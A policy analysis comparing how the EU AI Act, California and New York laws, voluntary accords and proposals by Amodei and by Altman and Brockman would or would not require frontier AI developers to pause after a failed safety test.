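| Law or agreement | Does it require tests? | Does it set a danger threshold? | Can anyone order a stop? | Must rivals stop too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No, only a compute level at which the duties begin | Yes, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | Each signatory sets its own | The signatory must stop itself; the Commission keeps its powers under the Act | No |
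| California's SB 53 | Only those in the developer's own framework | Each developer sets its own | No | No |
| California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Private certifiers would set them for developers that apply | The certifiers could set one | No, but a developer could lose its certificate | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Only those in the developer's own framework | Each developer sets its own | No | No |
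| White House Accord (voluntary) | An outside auditor, but no set tests | No | No | No |

Under the EU AI Act, developers must test general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

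This power can stop a model, but it comes late because the Act excludes most research and development before a model reaches the market. The Act is therefore poorly suited to halting a training run or a model that only the company's staff use.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, covers earlier stages too. Signatories promise to proceed with development, release or use only if they find the model's systemic risks acceptable. This commitment is an evaluation gate, but each signatory writes the criteria and applies them to its own models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

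In the earlier example, A's failed biology test would not oblige B and C to stop under either the Act or the Code. The Commission could examine their models because of the failure, but it would need grounds to act against each one. This requirement protects a rival whose model is safe, but it could also leave a dangerous model on sale while officials built their case.

### Why a duty to publish is not a gate

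California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they will do if it could. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

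Suppose developer A commits in its framework not to release a model that scores above 60% on a biology test unless it has added filters. Its new model scores 65%, and the filters are not ready. If A releases the model anyway, it breaks the law. But if A first raises the limit to 70%, the release complies with the framework, and A has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons. A true gate would have a limit that someone else set and that A could not change after seeing the score.

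Requiring companies to publish their rules has some value because a company that rewrites them just before a release has to explain the change, and staff or journalists can compare the two versions. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law works by making bad decisions visible, and it may do so only after the model is released.

The $1 million fine is too small to change this, because a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about ten minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue.

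The document a developer files to comply with the law may also differ from the policy that guides its decisions. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a promise to delay a model appears only in the policy, California may be unable to enforce it.

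New York came closer to imposing a gate. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and largely follows California's law, though developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The term "unreasonable" would have meant little until a court interpreted it, but the ban would have given the state grounds to act against a dangerous release even if the developer had followed its own framework.

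SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California, would let the state license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. A developer that failed certification could carry on without it, so the scheme resembles a gate only if the threat of lawsuits is strong enough that no developer wants to release a model without that defence. It could also recreate the race to the bottom among auditors, because developers would choose their certifiers.

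### Federal tests that cannot block a release

Federal testing was still voluntary in late 2026. Masnick (2026) describes a White House framework under which developers can submit new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Keeping the tests themselves secret may make sense, but rival developers cannot respond to a failure if they do not know what counts as failing.

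On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which deals with how companies govern themselves. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed the accord, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he objects to relying on such promises because a single company breaking its word could endanger the public.

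A law can require testing without creating a gate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

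Suppose six developers each produce four models a year, as in the earlier example, and CAISI has one team that needs four weeks per model. CAISI could test 13 of the 24 models, and if developers didn't have to wait for it, the other 11 would reach the public untested. If they did have to wait, the shortage of testers would hold back safe models, and companies would have a reason to lobby for a larger CAISI budget. Requiring developers to wait is harder on them but much closer to Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

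The institute also questions whether government should rely on private assessors, who would have to build their profession from scratch. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. This seems right for now, although Alaga and Schuett worry that a government may be lenient with its own industry.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

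On 30 November 2026, two leading developers proposed going further. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a rule tying the pace of development to safety. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he had already called in June for mandatory testing covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

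The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that they would have to assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training it or using it internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would then test it. If the model posed an unacceptable risk, regulators could block its release, further training or internal use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) adds that regulators would have to follow clear procedures.

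Amodei's proposal applies at nearly every point where a gate can be placed, including the two that European law barely covers. It closely resembles the part of Alaga and Schuett's fourth version that deals with the developer whose model fails a test. One difference is that their scheme requires a pause after a failure, whereas Amodei's regulator could choose whether to impose one.

Embedded evaluators would support the tests by checking how a developer works. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let some in, on the terms described earlier, but the law would also require this of companies that have not promised it.

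The speed limit would require a developer that trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction. Alaga and Schuett's scheme has no equivalent to this wait, which would apply to every such model whether or not it had failed a test.

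The wait restrains development most when new models appear fastest. If a developer finishes a model every 120 days, a 90-day wait leaves 30 days to use the newest model in building its successor. If automation shortens the cycle to 60 days, the newest model cannot be used for this at all. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is testing would still leave 46 of the 60 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* presents the gap between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 as a sign of the pressure on developers to keep pace.

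The wait has a loophole because the developer could keep using its previous model, which might be only slightly worse at research. The agency would also have to decide what counts as "much more capable", and a developer might stay below that threshold by releasing several modest updates instead of one large one.

The last element is a paired threshold, under which regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He proposes no figures and would let a qualified agency set the levels. As under the developers' own frameworks, a company whose safeguards were ready would not have to pause.

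The five elements do not require B and C to stop when A's model fails. A regulator with evidence about A could test B's and C's models and block them too, but only one at a time. Adding a temporary duty to restrict similar models during those tests would make Amodei's law very similar to the fourth version.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and would keep developers liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the new rules. SB 813, by contrast, would give certified developers a legal defence. Amodei's approach seems safer, because a developer that knows of a danger the official tests missed would still have a reason to act on it.

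### Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. As described earlier, the limits would rise in steps, with safeguards proved before each new level. They could also rise as human abilities grew.

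Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A model might therefore pass every safety test and still exceed the proposed limit, so this part of their argument goes further than most evaluation gates. In that respect the proposal resembles the standing limit described earlier, though OpenAI wants to keep building more capable AI and would raise the limit.

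| Question | Alaga and Schuett's fourth version | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a stop? | A failed test | An unacceptable risk, or capability that has outrun safeguards | Reaching a level without proof of adequate safeguards |
| Who decides? | A regulator, advised by an auditor | A government authority | Not specified |
| What happens to rivals? | The regulator alerts them and asks them to pause similar work | They face the same law, but no automatic pause | They share the same limits |

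OpenAI's proposal is stronger on coordination because it would apply one limit to every developer at the same time. Altman and Brockman have a practical reason to want this, since OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

OpenAI's proposal includes a shared limit, but it is much weaker on enforcement than Amodei's, which has an enforcer but no shared pause. OpenAI's proposal has no enforcer so far, and UA.News notes that OpenAI explains neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If the developers set the limits by agreement, they would also face the antitrust problem that a law avoids. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level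 idea" whose details would matter a lot. It may be unfinished, since *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces it to an essay that Pachocki had published only eight days earlier.

### Regulatory capture and fixed costs

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition, a problem known as regulatory capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. But a company can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit it.

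Fixed costs could favor large companies even if nobody intended it. If testing, auditing and legal advice cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of it on them, while one with $500 million would spend 4%.

Critics gained another argument in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. According to UA.News, one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok has answered the general charge of regulatory capture by arguing that capture usually happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are largely wary of the industry. That is true of the present debate but may be less true of the technical committees that would later choose the tests.

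In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This is a serious objection to any legal gate, because an official who can block training could use that power to punish a company for its politics or to help a favoured rival. Published thresholds, written reasons for decisions and quick appeals to a court would reduce this risk, though a developer might use an appeal to keep a dangerous model running.

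For smaller companies, Amodei mainly proposes an exemption, and SB 53 does much the same through its revenue threshold. A revenue threshold is easy to apply, but it can exempt a small company with a very capable model. Compute thresholds can also leave out capable models. DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall below both the European and Californian thresholds, although the European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

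Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint, because they could never fully comply with an order to recall a model, which leaves only the gate before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had released an open-weight model, v3.2, without describing any safety tests beforehand. The article described the model as probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but cited the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a warning. Copies of that model kept circulating after people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material and the original was taken down.

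If an open model passed a test before release, its developer would lose little more than time. If it failed, the developer might have to abandon open release, because anyone who downloads the weights can easily remove filters. The burden on open developers would therefore fall mainly on those with dangerous models.

### The White House and the new Congress

President Trump opposes any slowdown. InfoCom reports that he has argued for milder rules on the grounds that China might catch up, and has warned that strict regulation could hold back American progress.

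Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to keep its lead. He wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres elsewhere and protect model weights from theft. This would give more time for safety, though how much is uncertain. He says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If a 90-day wait delayed American progress by its full length, it would use up a quarter to half of that lead, and repeating it with each new model could use up the rest. The actual delay should be smaller, because developers could continue with older models.

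Others think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and testing but doubts they will have much force unless the law settles who judges them. He suspects that a company such as xAI or Meta could satisfy the wording of a reporting rule without revealing much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Such a ban would apply regardless of how a model performed in safety tests.

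Congress may become more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 290 representatives and 67 senators, so at least 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

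Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster. A single large state can influence developers everywhere, because a company is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for California. Differing state thresholds would complicate a coordinated pause, though, since a model might fail in one state and pass in another.

### China and international testing

A national law cannot stop a foreign developer's training run. The European Commission can keep a Chinese model off the European market, but it cannot make the company stop developing it or recall copies that people have already downloaded.

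In September 2026, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that officials planned another exchange by November. The channel could carry the kind of warning that starts a coordinated pause, but like the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, it does not require anyone to stop when a warning arrives.

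The nearest thing to an international gate is a promise that 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce the promise. Anthropic signed, and less than two years later it dropped a similar promise from its own policy.

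A binding version would need both countries to accept the same tests, or at least each other's results. Government institutes from several countries have run joint testing exercises since 2024, which helps them compare methods, but no government enforces a common pass mark. Even friendly countries would find it hard to agree on one, because a test that reveals how a model could attack a power station is also useful to anyone planning such an attack.

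Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Such a body could enforce the shared limits that OpenAI proposed in November. It would need the United States and China to let it inspect their leading developers and to obey its orders to stop. Until they agree, each government would decide for itself whether its developers should pause in response to a warning from the other country.
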